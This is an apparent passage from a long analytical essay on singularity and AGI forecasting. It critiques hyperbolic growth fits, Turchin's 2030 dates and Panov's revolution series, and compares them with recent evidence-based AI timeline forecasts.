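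Gollier (2003), in *Maximizing the expected net future value as an alternative strategy*, showed that averaging future values, rather than present values, makes the highest rate dominate the result. Suppose the market is equally likely to return 0% or 5% a year. In 200 years, a dollar becomes either one dollar or about 17,000 dollars, for a mean of about 8,600. A project that returns 1% for certain yields about seven dollars. The market has a far higher mean, although the investor has an even chance of ending up with a single dollar. Gollier thought both averages were arbitrary, because neither is based on what people want.

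Gollier and Weitzman resolved the conflict together in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009) by accounting for how much an extra dollar would be worth to people in each scenario. If the market returns 5% a year, people who plan their saving well will value an extra dollar in 200 years at only 1/17,000 of a dollar now, which exactly cancels the market's gain. With this adjustment, both methods give the same discount rate, which falls towards the lowest possible rate. Freeman's *Yes, We Should Discount the Far-Distant Future at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (2010) proves that a planner who maximizes average future value can reject projects that would make people better off.

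A mean forecast of output has the same flaw as an average of future values, because it counts every extra unit equally, however rich the world already is. If each doubling of output mattered equally, a forecaster would average the logarithms of output instead. In year 49.9 the hyperbola would then supply about a third of the average rather than 93%. It would still take over eventually, but it wouldn't reach half of the average until the last 36 minutes before the singularity date.

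### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009) later found, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, that an extreme case could dominate an average even if its probability shrinks towards zero. In the paper's model, a society has to estimate from limited data how widely future outcomes vary. If outcomes follow a bell curve and the society knows the curve's width, extreme outcomes are so improbable that they hardly matter. If it has to estimate the width, probability falls much more slowly as outcomes get more extreme, which gives the distribution a "fat tail".

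In the standard economic formula, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. This value rises faster than the probability of disaster falls, so the expected value of a little extra future consumption is infinite, and no finite amount of additional data changes that. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem" because it undermines standard cost-benefit analysis.

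Weitzman removes the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, which depends on how much people would pay to avoid a catastrophe. The minimum is about 1% of today's level if they value survival at 100 times a year's consumption, and about 0.1% if they value it at 1,000 times. But the answer then depends heavily on this minimum, and nobody knows what it should be.

Critics replied that the infinity comes from an unrealistic formula. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2010) compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution of global warming, both of which give about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C. It assumes that warming of T degrees cuts consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level. If extra consumption can become infinitely valuable, its average value is 13 times today's with the thin tail and infinite with the fat one. If its value stops rising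 once warming reaches 20°C, the average is 13 times today's with the thin tail and 21 times with the fat one. If it stops rising at 8°C, the averages are 12 and 11, which makes the thin-tailed distribution the more alarming one.

*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) adds that an outcome can dominate an average without affecting a decision. For example, if no policy could stop the very largest asteroids, they are no reason to spend more on asteroid defence. Nordhaus also objects that, under the standard formula, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision. The theorem holds only if the tail is very fat or the aversion to risk is very strong, and historical collapses in consumption do not appear to have a fat enough tail.

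Nordhaus's point about decisions applies to growth forecasts too. A pension fund that puts the chance of unlimited wealth at 10% still has to pay its members in the other 90% of cases. But someone planning for the earliest plausible date of a dangerous technology may have good reason to give that 10% more attention.

### Putting a cap on the hyperbola

The obvious way to fix the growth mixture is to cap the hyperbola. By year 50 the exponential has reached 4.48 times its starting level, so it contributes 0.9 × 4.48, or about 4.03, to the mean. A hyperbola that stops at level L contributes 0.1·L, which is more than half of the mean only if L is above about 40 times the starting level. This threshold depends on the probability assigned to the hyperbola.

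| Probability of the hyperbola | Cap needed to dominate the mean in year 50 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 444 times the starting level |
| 10% | 40 times |
| 30% | 10 times |
| 50% | 4.5 times |

If a forecaster expects output to stop at 20 times today's level, the hyperbola needs a probability above about 18% to dominate the mean. If the cap is several thousand times today's level, such as the limit that sunlight sets on energy use, a hyperbola with a 1% probability could dominate. The mean therefore depends mostly on the cap and the probability that the forecaster chooses, and past growth provides little evidence about either.

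The takeover is also temporary if output stays at the cap after reaching it. A 10% hyperbola with a cap of 100 dominates the mean from late in year 48 until about year 80, when the exponential overtakes it.

Limiting the growth rate instead of the level gives different results. If output can never grow faster than 5% a year, the hyperbola reaches only 6.8 in year 50, and the mean is 4.7, barely above the median. The hyperbola would not dominate the mean until about year 139. If the limit is 30% a year, the hyperbola reaches 41 in year 50, just enough to dominate the mean, and its share keeps rising. Much of the dispute about bottlenecks is over which of these limits is closer to the truth.

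### What should set a model's weight

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities as evidence arrives, shows how data should change a model's weight:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data under one model ÷ probability under its rival)

A model gains weight when it makes the observed data more probable than its rival does. In March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted AI time horizons much better than a hyperbola, which is evidence for giving the exponential more weight. But *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) notes that METR fitted the trend as though its estimated horizons were exact. A very uncertain recent horizon therefore counts as much as a well-measured older one, and the horizons of recent AI models are the most useful for telling the two curves apart.

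Curves that fit the past similarly well can also differ on whether growth will become infinite. Ord argues that, beyond the simplest equation, the returns to research over a finite period can't show whether progress will explode. Roodman describes a 1988 model by the economist Ronald Lee in which population and technology speed each other up, much as in Kremer's theory. In Lee's version, growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology, so growth accelerates forever without reaching infinity. A forecaster who considers only Kremer's version has therefore decided whether there will be a singularity by choosing that equation.

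Simplicity deserves some weight because a formula with many adjustable numbers can match almost any history. It therefore gives each possible history less probability, and Bayes' rule penalizes it for that. But people also favour simple functions because they are easy to work with, which is no evidence that the world follows them. For example, extending 3% annual growth backwards from today's $110 trillion economy gives a world output of about seven dollars for the year 1000. Exponentials and hyperbolas are both convenient formulas that fail when extended far enough, so the exponential isn't a neutral default that a hyperbola has to displace.

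A known mechanism is a better reason to give a model weight than a close fit to past data, because a forecaster can check whether the mechanism still operates. Kremer's feedback weakened considerably when richer parents began to have fewer children, and forecasters should then have given less weight to any curve that relied on it, however well it fitted the previous thousand years.

Roodman presents the long historical record as an "outside view", a forecast from base rates that sets aside the details of the present case. The inside view is a forecast from those details. On that view, world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poorer countries can't catch up forever. Roodman doesn't presume that the outside view should dominate, and hopes to learn from the disagreement between the two. This is more cautious than following whichever model grows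 fastest.

### How ordinary growth counts against a near date

A hyperbola that becomes infinite soon predicts fast growth now, so each year of ordinary growth should reduce its weight. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% probability to steady 3% growth and 10% to a hyperbola with ε = 1 that becomes infinite in 20 years. Under either model, actual growth varies independently each year around the prediction, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

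The hyperbola predicts growth of about 5.1% in the first year. If growth turns out to be 3%, that result was only 0.57 times as probable under the hyperbola as under the exponential:

e^(−(5.13 − 3)²/(2 × 2²)) = 0.57

The odds on the hyperbola fall from 1:9 to 0.57:9, a probability of 5.9%. The table continues the calculation for growth of exactly 3% every year. It also shows a hyperbola that starts at the same growth rate as the exponential and has a singularity 33 years away.

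| Years of 3% growth | Weight of a singularity 20 years from the start | Weight of one 33 years from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 5.9% | 10% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 10 | almost zero | 5.9% |
| 15 | almost zero | 0.7% |

The model with the nearer date is almost ruled out within five years. The one with the later date loses little weight in that time because it initially predicts almost the same growth as the exponential model. Real growth is less regular, and a boom or slump can affect several years in a row, so it would take longer to distinguish the models using actual data.

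This evidence still counts against a hyperbola even if the forecaster refits the date every year so that it always stays 33 years away. Each new date is a new hypothesis, and its probability should be only what the forecaster would have given it at the start, updated on everything observed since.

Steady growth is weaker evidence against models that don't predict gradual acceleration, such as Hanson's, in which growth jumps from one phase to the next. A feedback loop in AI software could also run for some time before it affects world output. A forecaster who relies on such a model should say in advance which data would count against it, for example a research speed-up that stops growing as AI improves.

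Even with ideal data, an observer may not be able to tell constant growth from accelerating growth until shortly before the singularity. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements the observer would need to see, assuming the observer knows the initial pace and the size of the possible acceleration. With improvements of 10% each and ε = 0.39, their formula gives about 29 for a 5% chance of each kind of error. At their illustrative starting pace, equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, those improvements would take about 11 months on average, and the singularity would follow about six months later. Actual observers see product releases and test scores rather than each improvement, so they would probably need longer.

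### Would the trend have survived a different history?

It is hard to know how much weight to give a trend that has no agreed mechanism. In 2012 the researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a test for such trends in the essay *Non-causal models*. Under his test, a trend is a poor guide to a predicted event if it is easy to imagine a plausible change to history that would alter one without altering the other.

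Armstrong's example is a theory that Western dominance was bound to follow four centuries after Martin Luther's protest of 1517. An asteroid hitting the English Channel would have prevented Western dominance without changing the date of the protest. If an earlier Luther had protested and the Church had quickly silenced him, the theory's prediction would have changed, but the rest of history would have been much the same.

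In Armstrong's view, Hanson's growth phases fail the test. A different climate or a better supply of animals to domesticate could have moved the start of farming by thousands of years. If humans had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might have been easier to preserve and copy into computers, perhaps by the 1960s or 1970s, even though the past growth rates in Hanson's model would have been the same. Kurzweil's trend covers the whole of evolution, so it fails for similar reasons. Moore's law passes because it had already continued through several changes of technology and use, and Armstrong could not think of a modest change to history that would clearly have broken it.

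Readers of the essay objected that how easily someone can imagine an outcome is a poor measure of whether it could have happened. Farming began independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years, so its timing may have depended less on luck than Armstrong supposed. One reader thought the test mainly favors trends with many repetitions, and counted about 25 for Moore's law and four for Hanson's model. Another pointed out that an asteroid in 1985 would have stopped Moore's law too. These are good reasons not to treat the test as conclusive, but using it does require a forecaster to state what a trend depends on.

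The hyperbola for world population does well on one version of the test. Roodman imagines a disaster that delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. If growth depends only on current size, a thousand-year pause delays the singularity by a thousand years but does not change the growth law.

The same curve is poor evidence about AI. The 1960 formula used only population estimates, so it would have given November 2026 even if nobody had ever built a computer, as long as population had grown the same way until 1960. Its date therefore can't be evidence of when machines will take over research.

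## Forecasts of a singularity around 2030 and the danger of relying on them

Turchin combines four dates, including the population formula's November 2026, to argue that history is approaching a break around 2030. The dates first appeared together in Turchin's *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI* (2019), under a heading that described all hyperbolic projections as converging "in the next two decades". The 2021 revision kept the dates and changed the heading to "around 2030".

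### Four dates and their average

Turchin's table gives each forecast's original date, an updated date based on later events, and a date for human-level AI and the start of "turbulence". Turchin uses this term for the wars and other catastrophes that very fast change could cause before the singularity.

| | Von Foerster (1960) | Vinge (1993) | Panov and Diakonov (1994) | Schmidhuber (2006) | Mean |
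|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original date | 2026 | 2005–2030 | 2004 | 2040 | 2019–2025 |
| Updated date | none | 2030 | 2024 | 2036 | 2030 |
| Human-level AI and turbulence | none | none | 2021 | 2030 | 2025 |

The three updated dates, 2024, 2030 and 2036, have a mean of 2030. Any three dates have a mean, so whether these converge depends on how close together they are. Turchin writes that most hyperbolic predictions fall within five years of 2030, but 2024 and 2036 are each six years away.

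The original dates were 36 years apart, and much of their convergence came from the updates. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. His "updated" date, 2030, is just the end of that range. Turchin gives no calculation for moving Schmidhuber's date from 2040 to 2036.

### How independent the dates are

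Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which is roughly exponential, so it doesn't belong in a list of hyperbolic forecasts. Of the three that remain, one is based on population, and Turchin accepts that its growth law stopped holding in the 1960s. Panov and Schmidhuber based the other two on the gaps between historical events that each of them chose, and Turchin describes their data as similar.

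Schmidhuber never relied much on his predicted date. In *The New AI* (2003), he arrived at about 2040 by extrapolating from the greatest moments in computing history, and called this a "very naive and speculative guess driven by wishful thinking". His essay *2006* (2007) again gave 2040 and placed the next milestone around 2020.

Turchin's list also leaves out later dates. Johansen and Sornette's date of 2052 was available for both versions of the paper, and Roodman's 2047 for the second. Adding these two to the three updated dates moves the average from 2030 to 2038. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, also reports that independent calculations agree, but on a date near the middle of the century. Those calculations are by Australian, Russian and American researchers, and the Russian one is Panov's. Panov's work has therefore been used to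 support dates of 2004, 2024 and roughly 2050.

If "all" in Turchin's heading includes biology, it is wrong by a much wider margin, because the hyperbola that Korotayev and Markov fitted to the diversity of life reaches infinity about 30 million years from now.

The forecasts all use a formula that must produce a date. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a blog essay from 2026, makes this unusually explicit. It fits hyperbolas to several measures of AI and rejects exponentials because they never become infinite: "We need a function that hits infinity at a finite time". According to press reports, the result was Tuesday 18 July 2034. Someone who considers only curves with a singularity will always find a date, usually within a few decades of the last data point.

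Turchin's paper also reaches a date in the 2020s without using a hyperbola. AI research began in about 1951. If 2018 was a random moment between that start and the creation of human-level AI, there was a 50% chance that human-level AI would arrive within another 67 years, by 2085. Turchin then cuts the wait to a tenth because the number of researchers had recently grown tenfold, which gives 2025. He calls this speculation. The date is in line with the other forecasts only because of this adjustment.

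### How one event moves the date

Panov's series shows how little it takes to move a fitted date. In his model each gap between revolutions is 2.67 times shorter than the one before. If the last gap lasted d years, the gaps still to come add up to

d/2.67 + d/2.67² + d/2.67³ + … = d/(2.67 − 1) = d/1.67

The singularity date is therefore the date of the last event plus d/1.67.

In Turchin's account, Panov's last two reference points are 1830 and 1950. They are 120 years apart, which puts the singularity 72 years after 1950, in late 2021. Turchin then replaces these with the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991 and the start of the neural-network boom in 2012. Those are 21 years apart, which moves the date to 2024.6. The table adds one pair that Turchin skips and three other plausible choices for the latest revolution.

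| Last two events | Gap in years | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| 1830 and 1950 | 120 | 2021.9 |
| 1950 and 1991 | 41 | 2015.6 |
| 1991 and 2007 (the iPhone) | 16 | 2016.6 |
| 1991 and 2012 (neural-network boom) | 21 | 2024.6 |
| 1991 and 2017 (the transformer, the design behind today's language models) | 26 | 2032.6 |
| 1991 and 2022 (ChatGPT) | 31 | 2040.6 |

Moving the latest event by one year moves the forecast date of the singularity by 1.6 years. A historian could defend any of the last four rows, whose forecasts span 24 years.

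The updated series also does not fit the factor of 2.67. If Panov's law had held after 1991, the next revolution would have come in 2006. Turchin's choice of 2012 makes the latest gap only 1.95 times shorter than the one before it. With that factor, the same two events give a singularity in 2034 instead of 2024. A single ratio is weak evidence about a long-run pattern, and a date that depends on a single gap is also weakly supported.

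Fitting a curve to the whole list makes the result less sensitive to the last two events, but the result still depends heavily on which recent events are listed. Malkov (2020), in the Russian article *On the Singularity in Biological and Social Evolution*, tested this by rewriting Panov's list from the point of view of a Christian in Nero's Rome. He kept the first fifteen events, from the origin of life to the Iron Age empires, and replaced the last five with Alexander's conquests, the expansion of Rome, the birth of Jesus, the crucifixion and Nero's accession. A hyperbola that ends in AD 64, when Rome burned and Nero blamed the Christians, fits this list about as well as one that ends in 2018 fits Panov's.

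The shortcut formula gives nearly the same answer. The crucifixion in AD 33 and Nero's accession in 54 are also 21 years apart, so the formula puts the singularity in AD 66 or 67, a time when some Christians expected the world to end soon.

Malkov repeats two similar examples from another Russian scholar, Dobrolyubov. An observer in England during the industrial revolution could have calculated that a singularity would occur in 1834. An observer impressed by cars, aircraft, radio and relativity could have dated it to 1914 and connected it with the First World War.

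Not every list of events produces a hyperbola, and Malkov found none when he applied the method to the twelve geological periods since the Cambrian. He thinks hyperbolic growth does appear when a system is moving from one stable state to another, because the feedbacks are temporarily strong, and that the fitted date shows roughly when the transition will end. On that reading, a singularity date doesn't indicate what follows, and a forecaster who wants to name an event for that year needs some other basis for it.

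### Why the dates slide forward

Suppose that history stopped accelerating in 1991 and revolutions have come every 21 years since. They would fall in 2012, 2033 and 2054. A forecaster who kept using Panov's factor would calculate a new singularity date after each one: 2024.6, then 2045.6, then 2066.6. Using the factor means assuming that future gaps will shrink, so the forecast singularity is always about thirteen years after the latest revolution, even though the revolutions are evenly spaced.

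A fitted hyperbola has to become infinite after its last data point, so once a predicted date has passed without a singularity, any new fit that includes recent data must give a later date. A forecast that was too early gets corrected once its date passes, but one that is too late can stand for decades before anyone finds out. Published corrections therefore mostly move the date later, even if the original forecasts were too late about as often as they were too early.

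Panov's predicted singularity date of 2004 passed without anything extraordinary, as Malkov remarks. Turchin's updated series placed revolutions in 2020 and 2023 and infinitely many more by the summer of 2024. Writing at the end of 2021, he counted the Covid pandemic as a possible match for the first and saw no other sign that history was speeding up much. The spread of chatbots could count as the second, but no events correspond to the rest.

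Postponing a forecast isn't necessarily bad, because when an event doesn't happen by the predicted date, the forecaster must eventually give a later date or drop the forecast. But the forecaster should also trust the method less after a miss. The 2019 and 2021 versions of Turchin's table are identical, even though, according to the 2021 introduction, some of the earliest predictions, for 2021 and 2022, had clearly failed.

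### A probability "close to one"

The most confident use of these dates is a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity*, published in the journal of the Russian Academy of Sciences, Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025) put the probability of AGI by 2027–2029 close to one because "these dates surprisingly coincide with the dates of the evolutionary singularity". They expect a period of 15 to 20 years in which human evolution could take one of several paths, and they hope for a "symbiosis" of people and AI.

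In 2018 Korotayev himself fitted the milestone lists, obtained 2027 and 2029, and interpreted the dates as the beginning of a slowdown. The curves have not changed since. If they are compatible with both a slowdown and the arrival of AGI, the prediction of AGI must come from evidence about AI.

The coincidence of dates adds little evidence, because the milestone lists end in the 1990s and would have given 2027 and 2029 regardless of what AI laboratories did in the next thirty years. The match would be informative only if the milestone curve tracked a real process that ends in AGI, which is disputed.

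An example with made-up probabilities shows how far a match could move a forecaster. Suppose that evidence about AI alone gives a 20% chance of AGI in those three years, and that the forecaster starts with 1% confidence that the milestone curve leads to AGI. Suppose also that a meaningless curve would have a one-in-ten chance of landing in the window, since compilers and AI forecasters both favour dates in the near future. The match then multiplies the odds on the curve by ten at most, which raises confidence in it from 1% to about 9%. The chance of AGI in the window becomes

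0.09 × 1 + 0.91 × 0.2 ≈ 0.27

The probability therefore rises from 20% to 27%. To reach 95%, the forecaster would have to be about 94% sure of the curve after allowing for all its flaws.

AGI may still arrive by 2029, and several forecasters with better evidence now think it could. If it does, the article's prediction will have come true for reasons unrelated to the Cambrian explosion or the fall of Rome.

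### Forecasts that start from AI

Surveys of AI researchers have given much later dates. In the best-known ones, researchers estimate when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, the median answer was 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. A 13-year shift between surveys a year apart is a reason to treat both medians with caution. According to the review, different wordings of the question also produce substantially different answers, and expertise in AI does not give anyone a track record in predicting AGI.

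Pooled public forecasts have been somewhat earlier. Turchin reports that in 2021 Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, gave a 25% chance of AGI before 2031 and a 50% chance by 2045.

Lee (2026), in the Korean essay *Will the AGI 2027 Forecast Be Graded?*, compares more recent predictions and finds that they often concern different things. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts and experienced forecasters, whose median date for AGI was 2050. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining the term, which will make the prediction hard to grade. The report does grade its own predictions, and counted two of its ten for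 the previous year as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has changed its forecasts repeatedly. It moved to later dates in 2025, then back towards earlier ones in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, went from late 2029 to mid-2028. The main reasons were METR's revised time horizons and the results of newly tested models.

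In August the team added a method that does not depend on whether time horizons follow a hyperbola. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that disagreement on this point can lead to "vastly different predictions". They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. The team estimates how long this gain takes to double and extends the trend to the level an automated coder would provide. This method still extrapolates a trend, but it uses a measure much closer to the feedback in which AI speeds up AI development.

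The largest change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7, five months earlier than in their 2025 scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A company with such a system would do better to rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress on the team, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029.

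Others have also revised their views. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Median 2047 |
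| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI, by the definition above | Median 2050 |
| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at nearly all mental work | 35–65% by the end of 2027 |
| Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |

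The economist Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings but later came to think people were reacting too strongly. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that faster AI research is evidence about the automation of AI research and about little else. People who expect a long wait usually accept that this automation is coming, but they doubt that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly become superhuman at everything, because other kinds of work need data that someone must first collect in the outside world. METR's study provides no evidence about that step. Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably caused some of the speed-up. If so, part of the speed-up came from spending and would fade if spending stopped growing so fast.

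The debate seems to be focused on the right question, because the two sides disagree about a specific step and new measurements can support either of them. Naam (2026) made a broader case against a fast takeoff in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September, before METR's study. Readers can ask how well that case has held up, which they can't do for a list of revolutions that ends in 1991.

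The evidence-based forecasts are unstable, though. The AI Futures Project moved its dates by a year or more in three months, largely because of one company's results. It published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors. It has moved its dates both later and earlier, which at least shows that evidence affects its forecasts.

### Planning for the earliest date

Turchin's case for early preparation holds even without the hyperbolic models. Half of the probability of dangerous AI lies before the median date, so a safety programme ready only by then has an even chance of being too late. Turchin therefore compares the problem to a bridge, where the question is when it might first fail.

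A bridge could fail this afternoon, so estimating the earliest date of failure requires a probability threshold. The same is true of estimating the earliest arrival of human-level AI. Turchin uses the first 10% of probability in the 2021 abstract, suggests 5% in another passage, and refers to the "first few per cents" in the introduction. In the 2016 survey of researchers that he relies on, the probability of human-level AI rises by about 1.25 percentage points a year. Counting from 2018, it reaches 5% in 2022 and 10% in 2026, so the choice between these thresholds moves the planning date by four years. Engineers can set a threshold for bridges because they know a good deal about how bridges fail and what it costs to strengthen them, but how AI might fail and what it would cost to make it safer are both guesses.

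Knowing the earliest date also doesn't settle how to divide the effort. Suppose some measures help only if dangerous AI arrives before 2030, and slow research helps only if it arrives later. If the chance of an early arrival is 10%, money does more good in the quick measures only if it would reduce the risk in an early arrival by more than nine times as much as research would in a late one. This might well be true at first, though it is unlikely to stay true as spending grows. If almost nobody is preparing for an early arrival, the first few precautions could be unusually effective, and some of them, such as outside testing, would be useful whenever dangerous AI arrives.

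The factor of nine falls to one when the chance is 50%. Anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's range of 35–65% by the end of 2027 doesn't need a special rule about the earliest dates, because the median date is almost as early.

Turchin concedes part of this. If the probability of AGI is 1.25% a year, the chance that it arrives tomorrow is about 0.003%, which is already too high by the strictest standards for global catastrophes. But little can be done by tomorrow, and he warns that rushed action may impede slower efforts that offer the best overall chance of survival. For example, he expects that an attempt to ban AI quickly would fail and damage long-term safety work.

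### What it costs when a date passes

When a perfectly calibrated forecaster warns of a 10% chance of an event, the event will not happen nine times out of ten. Most of the audience will remember the date and forget the percentage. Turchin repeats that the earliest date is not a prediction of when AI will arrive, yet the title of the 2021 version is *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*. If nothing happens by 2030, many people will decide the forecast was wrong and be less likely to believe the next warning, even if its evidence is much better.

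Bold forecasts about AI already have a reputation for missing their dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, had settled five well-known predictions by September and marked four as misses, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. People tend to remember predictions like these, but the five are not a representative sample because they were chosen for being attention-grabbing.

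Relying on an early date also harms long-term work, though less visibly. A foundation that in 2018 planned around a singularity in 2022 would have had reason to reject any project that needed more than four years. Eight-year research begun in 2018 would be finishing now, when several forecasters think it is most needed. Turchin advises that if the singularity comes early, there is no time to develop a perfect theory of AI safety and persuade everyone to adopt it. He suggests concentrating AI research in an international body under the United Nations, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN. That may be good advice for a short deadline, but it could also discourage theoretical work that turns out to have more time than anyone expected.

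Acting in haste on such a forecast could increase the danger. The journal's reviewers recommended that Turchin remove specific dates from the 2019 paper because the dates might lead some states to pursue AI more aggressively. A government that believes the first powerful AI will determine who rules, and that it will arrive by a certain year, has a strong reason to speed up and spend less time on safety, which would help bring about the predicted event. Turchin restored the dates in 2021, arguing that states had already made their choices and that other people had published similar predictions.

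That reply is now hard to dispute for dates in general, but the reviewers' concern still applies to how confidently people state those dates. A probability "close to one" in the journal of a national academy gives officials a much stronger reason to race than a 10% chance does, and in this case the confidence comes from a coincidence.

### What it costs to ignore a real acceleration

The failure of the forecasts for 2004, 2024 and November 2026 is a reason to distrust methods based on census figures and lists of historical events. It doesn't show how fast AI systems are improving, because none of those forecasts measured that. It would therefore also be a mistake to dismiss every near date for advanced AI as another false alarm.

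Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters, people with the best records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, and they did so only slightly. If they promised something in six months, assuming it would take six to 18 months would have given fairly accurate forecasts. A missed deadline of that kind is weak evidence that the promised advance will never happen.

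| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
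| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The last forecast was off by 28 years. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had given it only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Many of these misses share a cause, so they are less independent than they look. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and Todd's early forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so a single misjudgement made a set of predictions too slow.

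A planner who relied on the cautious forecasts would have had less time than expected to prepare for AI systems that can do advanced mathematics or work alone for hours. Safety tests, security and laws take time to put in place, and a late start can't be made up afterwards, whereas an unnecessary precaution can usually be withdrawn.

Most of the same forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now. GDP alone would have shown no acceleration during the 18 months in which AI surpassed nearly every forecast of its capabilities.
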